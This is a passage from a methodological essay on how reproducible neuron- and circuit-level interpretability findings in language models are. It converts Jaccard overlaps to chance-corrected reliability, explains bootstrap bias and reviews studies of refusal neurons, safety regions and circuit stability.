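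Now give every neuron in the pool an indicator, equal to 1 if a run selects it and 0 otherwise. In each run the indicator has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). A fraction pD of the pool has a 1 in both runs, so the covariance between the runs is pD − p². That covariance estimates the between-unit variance, since lasting differences between neurons are what make two runs agree more often than chance. Dividing it by the total variance gives

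ICC = (pD − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = (D − p) / (1 − p)

The ICC of the indicator is 0 when two selections share a fraction p of their members, the average for random selections, and 1 when they are identical. It therefore equals the chance-corrected overlap.

| Jaccard index J | Shared fraction D (also the ICC when p is tiny) | ICC if each run selects 10% | ICC if each run selects 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
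| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With 50 neurons out of 350,000, p is 0.00014 and the correction makes no practical difference. The correction matters when each run selects a large part of the pool. If each run selects 30%, random sets have a J of about 0.18, so a reported 0.2 is hardly better than chance.

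The coefficient describes the yes-or-no decision of a single run, and any hidden facet, such as a fixed wording, still counts as signal.

### Stability indices from feature selection

Statisticians who pick a few useful variables out of thousands met this problem before interpretability researchers did. They call it the stability of feature selection, where a "feature" is any input variable, such as the activity of a gene, and has nothing to do with sparse autoencoders. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed the index

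(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

Two sets of k can share at most k members, and two random sets share k²/N on average. Dividing every term of Kuncheva's index by k gives (D − p)/(1 − p), the ICC derived above. In Kuncheva's example, two runs on ten features have two of their top three in common, which gives an index of 0.52 and a J of 0.50. Kuncheva also generated ten random orderings of the features and compared their first k members for every k. The index stayed near zero, while the average J rose steadily as k approached the size of the pool.

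By 2018 at least 15 stability measures were in use. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, warn that with so many to choose from, researchers may drift towards the one that makes their method look best. They listed five properties that a measure should have, including a correction for chance and a maximum that only identical sets can reach, and found that none of the 15 had all five. Kuncheva's index failed only because it requires sets of equal size. Their own measure works from how often each feature appears over M runs:

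stability = 1 − (average variance of the indicators) / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the average share selected. Nogueira and colleagues proved that this measure equals Kuncheva's index when all sets have the same size. They also proved that it equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, when each run is treated as a rater who marks every feature as either selected or rejected. They note that statisticians had already linked Fleiss' kappa to the ICC. Two years earlier, Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, had found that the ordinary Pearson correlation has all the properties they required.

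Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from research on agreement between raters, which labels values below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent. When a small set is selected from a large pool, these limits correspond to J values of 0.25 and 0.60. The labels are conventions, and neither limit measures how much damage an error would do.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* corrects for chance differently, by dividing J by the value expected under random selection. This ratio, called lift, is hard to compare between studies because its maximum depends on the size of the pool. For the ten best features out of about 250, random selection gives a J of about 0.02, so perfect agreement gives a lift of nearly 50. The study reports a lift of 44 in its most stable condition, which means a J of about 0.9. If the pool held 10,000 features, the same lift would mean a J of only 0.02.

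### Pools, set sizes and averages

The formula requires a pool, and the researcher has some freedom in defining it. Suppose a screening step leaves a shortlist of 500 candidates, each run selects 100 of them, and J is 0.2. The ICC is 0.17 if the pool is the shortlist (p = 0.20), and 0.33 if the pool is all 350,000 neurons. Both figures are correct, but the second is higher because it also counts agreement on neurons that the screening had already removed. A study that screens its neurons should use the shortlist as its pool if both runs started from the same one.

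When the two sets differ in size, D becomes 2m divided by the sum of the sizes, and p becomes the average share. The relation D = 2J/(1 + J) still holds, and (D − p)/(1 − p) equals the measure of Nogueira and colleagues. But unequal sizes limit how high the overlap can go. When Méloux and colleagues changed the settings of their circuit-finding method, one model's circuits for the same task ranged from 3 to 12 edges. Even if the 12-edge circuit contained all of the 3-edge one, J would be only 0.25 and D 0.40. A low converted value can therefore mean that two runs select different numbers of units but rank them in much the same order.

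Converting an average J also overstates the average D, because D rises more slowly as J increases. If half of all pairs of runs have a J of 1.0 and half have 0.2, the average J is 0.6, which converts to 0.75, but the average D is only 0.67. The error grows with the spread of J across pairs. In one of the bootstrap experiments by Méloux and colleagues, J had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The mean converts to 0.56, and allowing for the spread lowers this to about 0.5.

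An overlap also counts two nearly identical units as completely different, so runs that choose arbitrarily between correlated neurons, as sparse probes do, will often seem to disagree. Nogueira and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which 50 of 100 features were relevant and strongly correlated with each other. A classifier tuned only for predictive fit had a stability of 0.34. Stronger regularization made it keep correlated features together and raised the stability to 0.98, while the error rate was 14% in both cases.

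Some measures give partial credit for similar features. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several of them on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. All of them differed strongly from the unadjusted measure, which gives no partial credit, and the one without a correction for chance also differed strongly from the rest. Partial credit is reasonable if the claim is that some group of related neurons drives refusal, but the unadjusted overlap is the right measure if the claim is that these particular fifty neurons do.

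### Intersections over many sets

Some studies run a procedure many times and report how many units appear in every set. The conversion from J to D doesn't apply to this figure, even as a fraction of the union, because J compares only two sets. For example, if ten sets of 100 neurons share a core of 75 and no two sets share any other neuron, the union contains 75 + 10 × 25 = 325 neurons. The intersection of all ten sets divided by their union is then 75/325, or 0.23. Any two of the sets share 75 neurons out of 125, so J is 0.60 and D is 0.75. Putting 75/325 into the formula would give 0.38, half the correct value.

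The gap widens with the number of runs, because a neuron drops out of the common core if any run omits it. If each of 100 neurons had an independent 90% chance of selection in every run, about 81 would appear in both of two runs but only about 35 in all of ten. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once, the most frequently selected edge appeared in 91.5% of 330 circuits. No edge therefore appeared in all of them, although many pairs of circuits overlapped.

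A reader also cannot recover the average pairwise overlap from the overlap across many lists. *Comparison and evaluation of methods for generating differentially expressed gene lists* applied ten selection methods to the same data and found that only 21.6% of the top 100 genes were in all ten lists. The average pairwise overlap could be anywhere from 21.6%, if no two lists shared any other genes, to about 91%, if every other gene were missing from just one list.

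Selection frequencies solve this problem because they determine the average overlap. Nogueira and colleagues proved that the average number of units shared by two sets equals the average set size minus the sum, over all units, of the variance in whether each unit is selected. For a unit selected in a fraction f of M runs, this variance is f(1 − f) × M/(M − 1). In the invented example, the 75 core neurons have a variance of zero. The other 250 each appear in one run out of ten and have a variance of 0.1, for a total of 25. The average overlap is therefore 100 − 25 = 75, which matches the 75 core neurons that every pair of runs shares. If a study publishes these frequencies, readers can compute the coefficient without comparing every pair of runs.

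### Bootstrap resamples share their data

A bootstrap resample is a set of n prompts drawn with replacement from an original set of n. Researchers often draw a hundred resamples, repeat the analysis on each and report how well the results agree. But the resamples all come from the same original set, so they share its quirks. If a few odd prompts happen to give neuron 812 a high score, most resamples will contain some of them and the neuron will score high again.

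For mean scores one can work out the size of the effect. Let V be the variance between neurons' true means, and e the error variance of a mean over n prompts. Two fresh samples share only the true means, so their expected correlation, the fresh-sample reliability, is

r = V / (V + e)

Two bootstrap resamples share the parent's mean scores, which have the variance V + e because they include the parent's own error. Redrawing then adds a second error to each resample, again with a variance of about e. The bootstrap correlation is

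b = (V + e) / (V + 2e)

Dividing top and bottom by V + e, and noting that e/(V + e) is 1 − r, gives

b = 1 / (2 − r)

If the scores are pure noise, r is 0 and b is 0.5, so a researcher should expect two bootstrap resamples to correlate at 0.5 even when the neurons do not differ at all. Solving for r gives r = 2 − 1/b, so a bootstrap correlation of 0.60 implies a fresh-sample reliability of only 0.33, while 0.80 implies 0.75 and 0.90 implies 0.89. The bias is serious for unreliable scores but negligible for very reliable ones. It is larger when a study compares each resample with the original dataset, since pure noise then gives a correlation of about 0.71.

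Drawing subsamples without replacement has the same defect. If each subsample contains a fraction f of the parent dataset, mean scores from two subsamples correlate at f even when the data are pure noise. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) ranked 5,852 genes by how strongly their activity correlated with survival in a group of 77 patients, took the top 70, and repeated this with other groups of 77 drawn from the same 96 patients. Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, and their lists shared 33.7 genes on average. When the 77 were drawn with replacement, the lists shared only 12.2. If the gene scores had been mean scores of pure noise, the expected correlations would have been about 0.80 without replacement and 0.45 with it. Independent studies agreed even less. One published list of 456 genes and another of 231 had only 17 in common,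 although those studies also differed in patients and technology.

The effect of shared data can also be mistaken for a benefit of larger samples. In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, the average overlap between lists of 100 genes rose from 1.33% with 100 patients to 16.56% with 600. All the patients came from one pool of 1,372, so two random samples of 600 share about 262 patients, or 44% of each sample, compared with 7% for samples of 100. Larger samples reduce error, but part of the increase in overlap must come from the shared patients.

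The formula b = 1/(2 − r) is valid only for mean scores. Membership in a selected set also depends on how many neurons lie near the cutoff and how far the top ones stand out. For sets, the argument therefore gives only the direction of the bias: bootstrap overlaps tend to be too high, though even this isn't guaranteed. Méloux and colleagues found a lower average J between bootstrap resamples (0.561) than between newly generated datasets (0.790). Either the selection step reversed the bias or the two sets of data differed in more than sampling method. The second explanation is more likely because the circuits' average error also differed, at 0.440 for the resamples and 0.300 for the new datasets.

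Drawing more resamples does not help. Nogueira and colleagues derived a confidence interval for their stability measure, and in simulations with 100 independent runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value about 94% of the time. If the runs are bootstrap resamples, however, the interval narrows around the bootstrap stability, so even a thousand resamples would not give a precise estimate of the stability across independent runs.

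### Disjoint samples

The remedy is to compare samples that have no prompts in common. In a split-half design, the researcher randomly divides the prompts in half, scores every neuron on each half and correlates the two sets of scores. The errors are then independent, so pure noise gives a correlation near zero. Because each half has only half the data, the researcher uses the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate the full-sample reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is here the correlation between the halves. A half-sample correlation of 0.60 implies a full-sample reliability of 0.75. The formula has the same form as the conversion from J to D, but it corrects for sample size and applies only to mean scores. Selected sets have no equally simple correction, so a researcher can report the uncorrected overlap between halves and note that full samples would probably overlap more.

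The estimate from a single split depends on how the prompts happen to be divided, so it is better to average over many random splits, although this adds no new data. Related prompts should stay in the same half. If a dataset contains three versions of a question about picking locks and they end up in different halves, the halves are no longer independent. When a program generates prompts from templates, the researcher can generate two separate full-size samples instead of splitting one. Either way, both samples usually share a wording, so wording remains a hidden facet.

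Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, tested how well such designs predict agreement between separate studies. Using four breast cancer datasets and 32 ways of selecting 100 genes, they measured overlap between samples that shared patients, between disjoint samples from one dataset, and between whole datasets. Results from disjoint samples were much like those between datasets, but results from samples that shared patients differed. Combining one method's selections over many bootstrap samples seemed to make it more stable, but the gain disappeared when the samples being compared were disjoint.

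For some methods, agreement was higher between datasets than between disjoint samples, which Haury and colleagues attribute mainly to the smaller size of the halves. Comparing disjoint samples also cannot reveal a bias that every sample shares. Two of the scoring rules picked very consistent lists that predicted relapse less accurately than random genes. These rules favoured genes with low activity and a few extreme values, regardless of how the patients fared.

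*Machine Learning methods for Quantitative Radiomic Biomarkers* selected measurements from medical images separately in two disjoint halves of a patient group, then compared the two sets with partial credit for similar measurements. To do this, it paired measurements across the sets so that the correlations within pairs were as high as possible. The same procedure would work for neurons, and reporting the ordinary overlap alongside it could show how much of the agreement depends on accepting similar neurons as substitutes.

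### Hard cutoffs

Even with independent samples, a converted overlap can be far lower than the reliability of the underlying scores, because small score changes near the cutoff change which items are selected. In the previous section's invented example, five wordings and four samples gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.82, which is also the expected correlation between two independent repetitions of the study. The table shows the chance-corrected overlap expected at correlations of 0.82 and 0.95 if scores follow a normal distribution.

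| Neurons selected | Overlap if scores correlate at 0.82 | Overlap if scores correlate at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Top 1% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Top 50 of 350,000 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Even with a reliability of 0.82, two runs would agree on only about 11 of their top 50 neurons, a J of roughly 0.13. Agreement gets worse as the selected share shrinks, because the differences between the selected neurons' scores become small relative to the error in those scores. Ein-Dor and colleagues found this pattern in real data on genes and patient survival. The relevant genes had correlations with survival of 0.3 to 0.5, and the typical error in a group of 77 patients was about 0.1, so genes ranked around 1,000th still had a noticeable chance of reaching the top 70.

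The heavy tails of attribution scores can also have the opposite effect, where the selected set stays the same but the order within it changes. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) illustrates this with simulated lists of the top 600 out of 2,000 features. Set-based measures, including Kuncheva's index, gave the same value whether the order within the lists was identical or random. Only a measure that used the ranks distinguished the two cases.

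You therefore can't tell from a published J alone whether the scores were noisy or whether many reliable scores lay close to the cutoff. Reporting the correlation between scores, or the overlap at several cutoffs, would separate the two cases. If the scores are reliable but the sets are not, researchers can still use the scores, for instance to weight neurons instead of selecting them. But a claim that fifty named neurons drive refusal is about which neurons belong in the set, so the converted overlap is the relevant reliability coefficient.

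## Variation from drawing a new sample of inputs

The smallest change when repeating a neuron-level study is to draw new prompts of the same kind and keep the model, wording, scoring method and selection rule the same. If a second sample of 200 harmful topics then gives different refusal neurons, the change of sample must be the cause. How often the selected neurons change depends on how much a neuron's effect varies between prompts and how many prompts the team averages over.

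### Why an effect differs from input to input

An ablation or patching score is the difference between two runs of the model on one input, so it depends on everything else that happens in those runs. A neuron may have a high activation on one prompt and almost none on another, and other neurons may compensate for its loss only on some prompts. In patching, the score also depends on the second prompt, which supplies the replacement value. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a component's effect as a random variable over pairs of prompts rather than a fixed property.

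Scores can differ widely even if a neuron always has the same effect on the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that silencing neuron 812 always lowers the log-odds by 1. On a borderline request with log-odds of 0.5, the probability of refusal falls from 0.62 to 0.38. On a blatant request with log-odds of 7, it falls from 0.9991 to 0.9975. The drop in probability is about 150 times larger on the borderline request. Measuring the effect in log-odds would remove this source of variation but not the others.

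### How averaging passes the variation on

If a neuron's effect has standard deviation s across inputs, its mean over n independent inputs has standard error s/√n. When s is half the mean, the standard error is 5% of the mean with 100 inputs and 1.6% with 1,000, which is small enough in both cases to show that the neuron has an effect.

Selecting neurons takes more data because the team has to distinguish each neuron from its neighbours in the ranking. Suppose the neurons on either side of the cutoff have mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs. If their effects vary independently, the team needs about 800 inputs before the gap is twice its standard error. If the standard deviations are 1.0, it needs 3,200. If the standard deviations are 0.5 but the effects have a correlation of 0.8, it needs only 160, because most prompts that raise one effect also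 raise the other.

In generalizability theory, this variation belongs to the neuron-by-sample component. In the earlier invented example, using 1,000 topics per sample instead of 200 would reduce that component from 0.10 to 0.02.

### Bootstrap evidence on circuits

Méloux and colleagues measured the variation for the 32,491 edges they analyzed in GPT-2 small, an early language model. An edge's exact effect often had a standard deviation close to half its mean. Patching every edge takes about 65,000 runs per input, so they computed exact effects only for this model and on two tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the greater-than task, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1347 to the year 13" with a later year.

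They then scored the same edges with edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation that multiplies the change in an edge's activation by a gradient. The approximate scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means shrank even more, so the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. In the example of the two neurons, raising the standard deviation from half the mean to the full mean quadruples the data needed. EAP always returns the same score for the same input, but its error depends on the input, which adds to the variation between inputs.

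Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and added a task in which a verb must agree in number with a noun. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each model and task, they made 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole search on each. The mean pairwise Jaccard index J was 0.561, which converts to an intraclass correlation of about 0.72. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets.

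| Task | Model | Edges in a typical circuit | Mean J, bootstrap | Converted | Mean J, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 21 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 16 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 7 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-tuned | 7 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
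| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement | Llama | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Verb agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement is trivial because the circuit is a single edge that every resample selects. Excluding that score lowers the mean J to 0.50 and the converted value to 0.67. In the seven-edge circuits, replacing two edges lowers J from 1 to 0.56, so the index is very coarse there.

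Circuits from newly generated datasets agreed better than bootstrap circuits in all seven non-trivial cases, even though a bootstrap is expected to overstate agreement. For the two Llama models on the indirect-object task, this may be partly because the bootstrap circuits were poor. They gave a different answer from the full model on 66% and 69% of inputs, compared with 15% and 22% for circuits from new datasets. On the greater-than task, however, the error rates were similar and circuits from new datasets still agreed better, possibly because those datasets were larger or more uniform than the originals. The figure of 0.72 is therefore not a clear upper limit on the agreement a fresh sample would give, or a good estimate of it.

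Méloux and colleagues also conclude that stability gets worse in larger models. The bootstrap evidence for this comes only from the indirect-object task, because the table has no greater-than result for GPT-2 small and only a trivial one for verb agreement. Even on the indirect-object task, the Llama circuits reproduced their models so badly that we can learn little from their instability about how stable a good circuit would be.

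### Newly drawn inputs

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) generated new inputs for every repetition instead of bootstrapping. Their task was to copy a word. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They searched for circuits in five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, using 1,050 training sequences per draw and three draws per condition. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes each one whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. The table compares draws under the same condition and corrects for chance using the share of edges selected.

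| Model | Edges selected | Mean J | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.54 |

Agreement here tracks the share of edges selected more closely than model size, although the larger models again look less stable. Pythia-1B, for example, keeps a larger share of edges than Pythia-410M and has slightly higher agreement. Selecting a smaller share of edges is enough to lower overlap, so these figures do not show that larger models have noisier effects.

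Bayat Makou and colleagues also sorted words into bands by how common they were. Circuits from different bands overlapped little, but J was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower between bands than between two draws from the same band. Without the repeated draws, they could have wrongly concluded from the low overlap between bands that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Circuits that differed between draws worked about equally well. A circuit's accuracy on test data from another draw was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on data from its own draw. In Pythia-1.4B, this held even though only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits. A new sample would therefore still support the claim that some small circuit can do the copying, but mostly not claims about which edges it contains. Keeping only the edges that most draws selected raised accuracy by about five percentage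 points, so repeating the search can improve the circuit as well as test it.

For neurons, the most direct evidence comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*. They scored neurons in Qwen3-4B by how strongly each contributes to its block's output in the direction of that output, with a penalty for uncertainty. They then compared the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer, as scored on 378 Python programming problems, with the top 1% from smaller subsets of those problems. The overlap (J) was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300.

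Each subset is part of the full set, which inflates their agreement. If the scores were pure noise, the correlation between the subset mean and the full-set mean would equal the square root of the subset's share of the problems, which gives 0.89 for 300 problems and 0.16 for 10. The result for 10 problems is therefore more impressive, and it converts to an intraclass correlation of about 0.73. But the score measures a neuron's share in its block's output, not its effect on the answer, so neurons that are active on almost any text can rank high in every sample. Wang and colleagues use a separate filter to remove such neurons when they want ones specific to programming.

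*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that ablation scores can be stable for the same reason. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B by the effect of setting them to zero on ten questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% on those questions and by 24% on ten new ones. The same neuron had the largest effect on all twenty. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly constant. The neurons supply a signal that the model needs on every question, and there was no sign that they carry information about any particular capital. Repeating the ablation on new questions would keep giving similar scores without showing whether the neurons carry such information.

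### A score that follows the activation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that part of the instability found by Méloux and colleagues comes from the way EAP-IG uses integrated gradients. The method moves the whole input in a straight line from a corrupted prompt to the clean one, in K equal steps, and records the gradient at each step. Write a_k for the edge's activation after k steps and g_k for the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The two scores are

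integrated gradients = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + ... + g_(K−1)) / K

conductance = g_0 × (a_1 − a_0) + ... + g_(K−1) × (a_K − a_(K−1))

Integrated gradients give every step the same weight, while conductance weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. The scores differ because an activation may change unevenly even when the input changes at a steady rate, for example by staying almost still for half the path and then jumping.

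Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a path that has three stages:

| Stage | Movement of the activation | Gradient | Term in integrated gradients | Term in conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Total | 5/3 | | 10/9 | 2/3 |

The activation changes most in the stage where it doesn't affect the output. Its true contribution is 2/3. Conductance gives this value, but integrated gradients give 1.11. A second edge contributes exactly 1 and scores 1 by both methods, so integrated gradients rank the two edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real networks are not such sums, although the residual stream does add up the outputs of earlier blocks.

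Integrated gradients can add noise because they leave out a term that conductance includes. Conductance equals the integrated-gradients score plus K times the covariance, across steps, between the gradient and the movement of the activation. This covariance depends on where along the path the activation and the gradient change, which can differ between two inputs on which the edge has the same effect. When it does, integrated gradients give different scores to equal effects. The theorem is about correct order, however, and does not guarantee lower variance, so the claim about stability depends on the experiments.

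Wu and colleagues used the same three tasks with two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 inputs from about 10,000, which gives six pairs to compare. Two separate samples would share only about 100 inputs on average, so shared data explains far less of their agreement than it does in a bootstrap. They also analysed each sentence template separately, which removes the variation that arises in a mixed dataset when the balance of templates shifts from sample to sample.

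J was higher with conductance than with EAP-IG, or about the same, across models, tasks and circuit sizes. Wu and colleagues show these results as curves without a table of values, so the gain can't be converted into a single coefficient. The conductance circuits also reproduced the models' behaviour well, though not consistently better than the EAP-IG circuits did. This check matters because a method that always chose the same edges, regardless of the task, would be perfectly stable. In GPT-2 XL, conductance needed smaller circuits than EAP-IG for nearly all verb-agreement templates, but the results for the other two tasks were unclear.

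### What more inputs can and cannot cure

Méloux and colleagues distinguish approximation noise from real differences in effect between inputs. Averaging over more inputs reduces the error from both. If the real differences have variance τ² and the approximation errors have variance ε², and the two are independent, the error variance of a mean over n inputs is (τ² + ε²)/n. As n grows, the ranking by mean score stabilizes, and so does the selected set, unless units at the cutoff have equal means. A team can therefore get a reproducible set even when effects vary widely, if it uses enough inputs.

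Sampling more inputs does not remove a bias in the score. If integrated gradients overestimate the importance of the same edge on most inputs, a larger sample will make its wrong rank more stable. Correcting the rank requires a more accurate score or a check by patching.

A larger sample also does not reduce how much the effect varies from input to input. If an effect's standard deviation is half its mean, 1,000 inputs are enough to estimate the mean to within a few percent, but the effect on the next input is no less uncertain. If the effects are normally distributed, about one input in 44 has an effect opposite in direction to the mean. This spread matters more than the standard error of the mean for a monitor, which has to evaluate one conversation at a time. A team that scores inputs individually can report the standard deviation without further measurements.

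Some of the spread is harmless. When a set of edges carries all the information to the output, their conductance scores add up to the total change in the output, so the scores must be larger on inputs that evoke the behaviour more strongly. Wu and colleagues found that the most important edges account for most of this increase, a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. This variation mostly leaves the most important edges in the same order, like the correlated effects in the two-neuron example. However, it can distort tests on single inputs. On one verb-agreement sentence, a circuit's relative error was about 20, mainly because the calculation divides by the full model's response, which was close to zero.

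Other differences between circuits affect which answer they favour. Wu and colleagues compared the circuits for two verb-agreement sentences with different structures, one beginning "The senators like to watch television shows" and the other "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a J of only 0.13. On the second sentence, its own circuit favoured the correct verb form, as the full model did, but the first sentence's circuit favoured the wrong one. An average over both kinds of sentence could therefore be stable across samples without describing either kind.

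Yavuz found similar limits for neurons selected on questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Across three small models, copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Random neurons never had this effect. The 12 neurons selected for one question had much weaker effects on other two-step questions, so pooling the questions would average over sets that each affect mainly the question they were selected for.

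In 17 of the 28 cases, the 12 neurons also contained two non-overlapping subsets, each of which was enough to change the preferred answer. More data can show which subset has the larger average effect, but not that either is the only set responsible. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak, and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence still needs to be tested on new questions.

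## Safety and hallucination neurons under a change of dataset

A new sample from the same collection of prompts has roughly the same topics and style, while harmful requests from a different public collection can differ in topic, length and phrasing all at once. Neurons that drive refusal in general should be identified with either collection. Two 2026 studies measured how many safety neurons are found again after such a change, and their results appear to contradict each other. A 2026 study of hallucination neurons helps explain how a method can pick different neurons each time and still predict well.

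### Ten datasets of harmful requests

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested published methods for finding "safety regions", the parts of a model that change how safely it behaves when they are modified. They argue that a real safety region should be the same whichever harmful dataset is used to find it. They ran each method on ten datasets of the same size: the one from the original work and nine sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection. They then divided the number of units found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one.

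They also ran the same method on harmless instructions to get a "utility region", removed its units from each of the ten safety regions, and repeated the calculation.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten sets | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight, scored by its effect on the loss | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weight, scored by its effect on the output | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
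| SafeNeuron | Row or column of a weight matrix | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | Weight in a small trained add-on | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cutoffs. In Llama-2-7B, selecting 9% of the weights instead of 1% raised the overlap from 0.29 to 0.42 for SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.72 for Wanda.

NLSR's lowest overlap, 0.01 for Mistral-7B, is hard to interpret. The method trains an add-on to make the model safer and selects the largest 20% of the add-on's weights. If a new add-on is trained for each dataset, weights at the same position in two add-ons may serve different functions, so the low overlap may reflect retraining more than anything about safety.

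Another method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of consecutive layers. Only the run's broad location was repeatable, not its exact boundary. In the first step, the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests began to diverge at about the same middle layers on all ten datasets. The second step scales candidate layers up or down and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the original refusal counts. When they tried three sets of such questions, the peak counts for Llama-3-8B put the upper boundary at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on the set.

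### From ten sets to pairs

SafeNeuron is the method closest to a neuron-level search, although its units include parts of the attention block. For each harmful query, it scores a unit by how much the model's internal representation changes when the unit is removed, then keeps the top 1,000 units in each attention matrix it examines and the top 2,000 in each MLP matrix. It selects only the units kept for all 200 queries.

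An overlap of ten sets has no exact conversion to a reliability coefficient, but it does limit how much an average pair of sets can share. Write r for the ten-way overlap, and suppose that every neuron outside the common core appears in c of the ten sets. As fractions of the union,

average set size = r + (1 − r) × c/10

average number shared by two sets = r + (1 − r) × c(c − 1)/90

For Qwen2.5-7B, r is 0.48. The ratio of the second quantity to the first ranges from a low of 0.80 at c = 4 to a high of 0.95 at c = 9, and it stays within this range even if c varies between neurons.

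| Model | Ten-way overlap | Shared fraction, average pair | Ten-way overlap after the subtraction | Shared fraction after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.52 to 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.58 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.50 to 0.91 |

Before the subtraction, then, two datasets give SafeNeuron sets that share at least 80% of their members on average. Correcting for chance makes little difference. Even if the method selected 20% of all units, the correction would lower the overlap only from 0.80 to 0.75. Li, Su and colleagues describe the overlaps as low to moderate, which is fair for the overlap among ten sets but too pessimistic for the overlap between two. After the subtraction, the limits imply only that an average pair shares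 at least about half its members.

Nine of the ten datasets came from the same collection, so one can roughly separate the effect of drawing new queries from that of changing the collection. For Llama-3-8B after the subtraction, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The other nine must therefore have had an overlap of only about 0.25 among themselves, so most of the loss occurred without any change of collection. Changing the collection still mattered, since every pair that included the original dataset had a Jaccard index at least 0.10 lower than any other pair.

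The strict selection rule probably contributes to the loss from redrawing. If a unit must rank high on all 200 queries to be selected, one with a 99.5% chance of ranking high on each query has only a 37% chance of selection. Such a unit will often be selected in one draw but not in another, even though its behaviour is almost constant. A rule based on the average score would be less sensitive to a few low scores.

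Li, Su and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar topics gave regions that overlapped more, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda correlations are less certain than their p-values indicate, because they are based on ten pairs of five datasets, and pairs that share a dataset are not independent.

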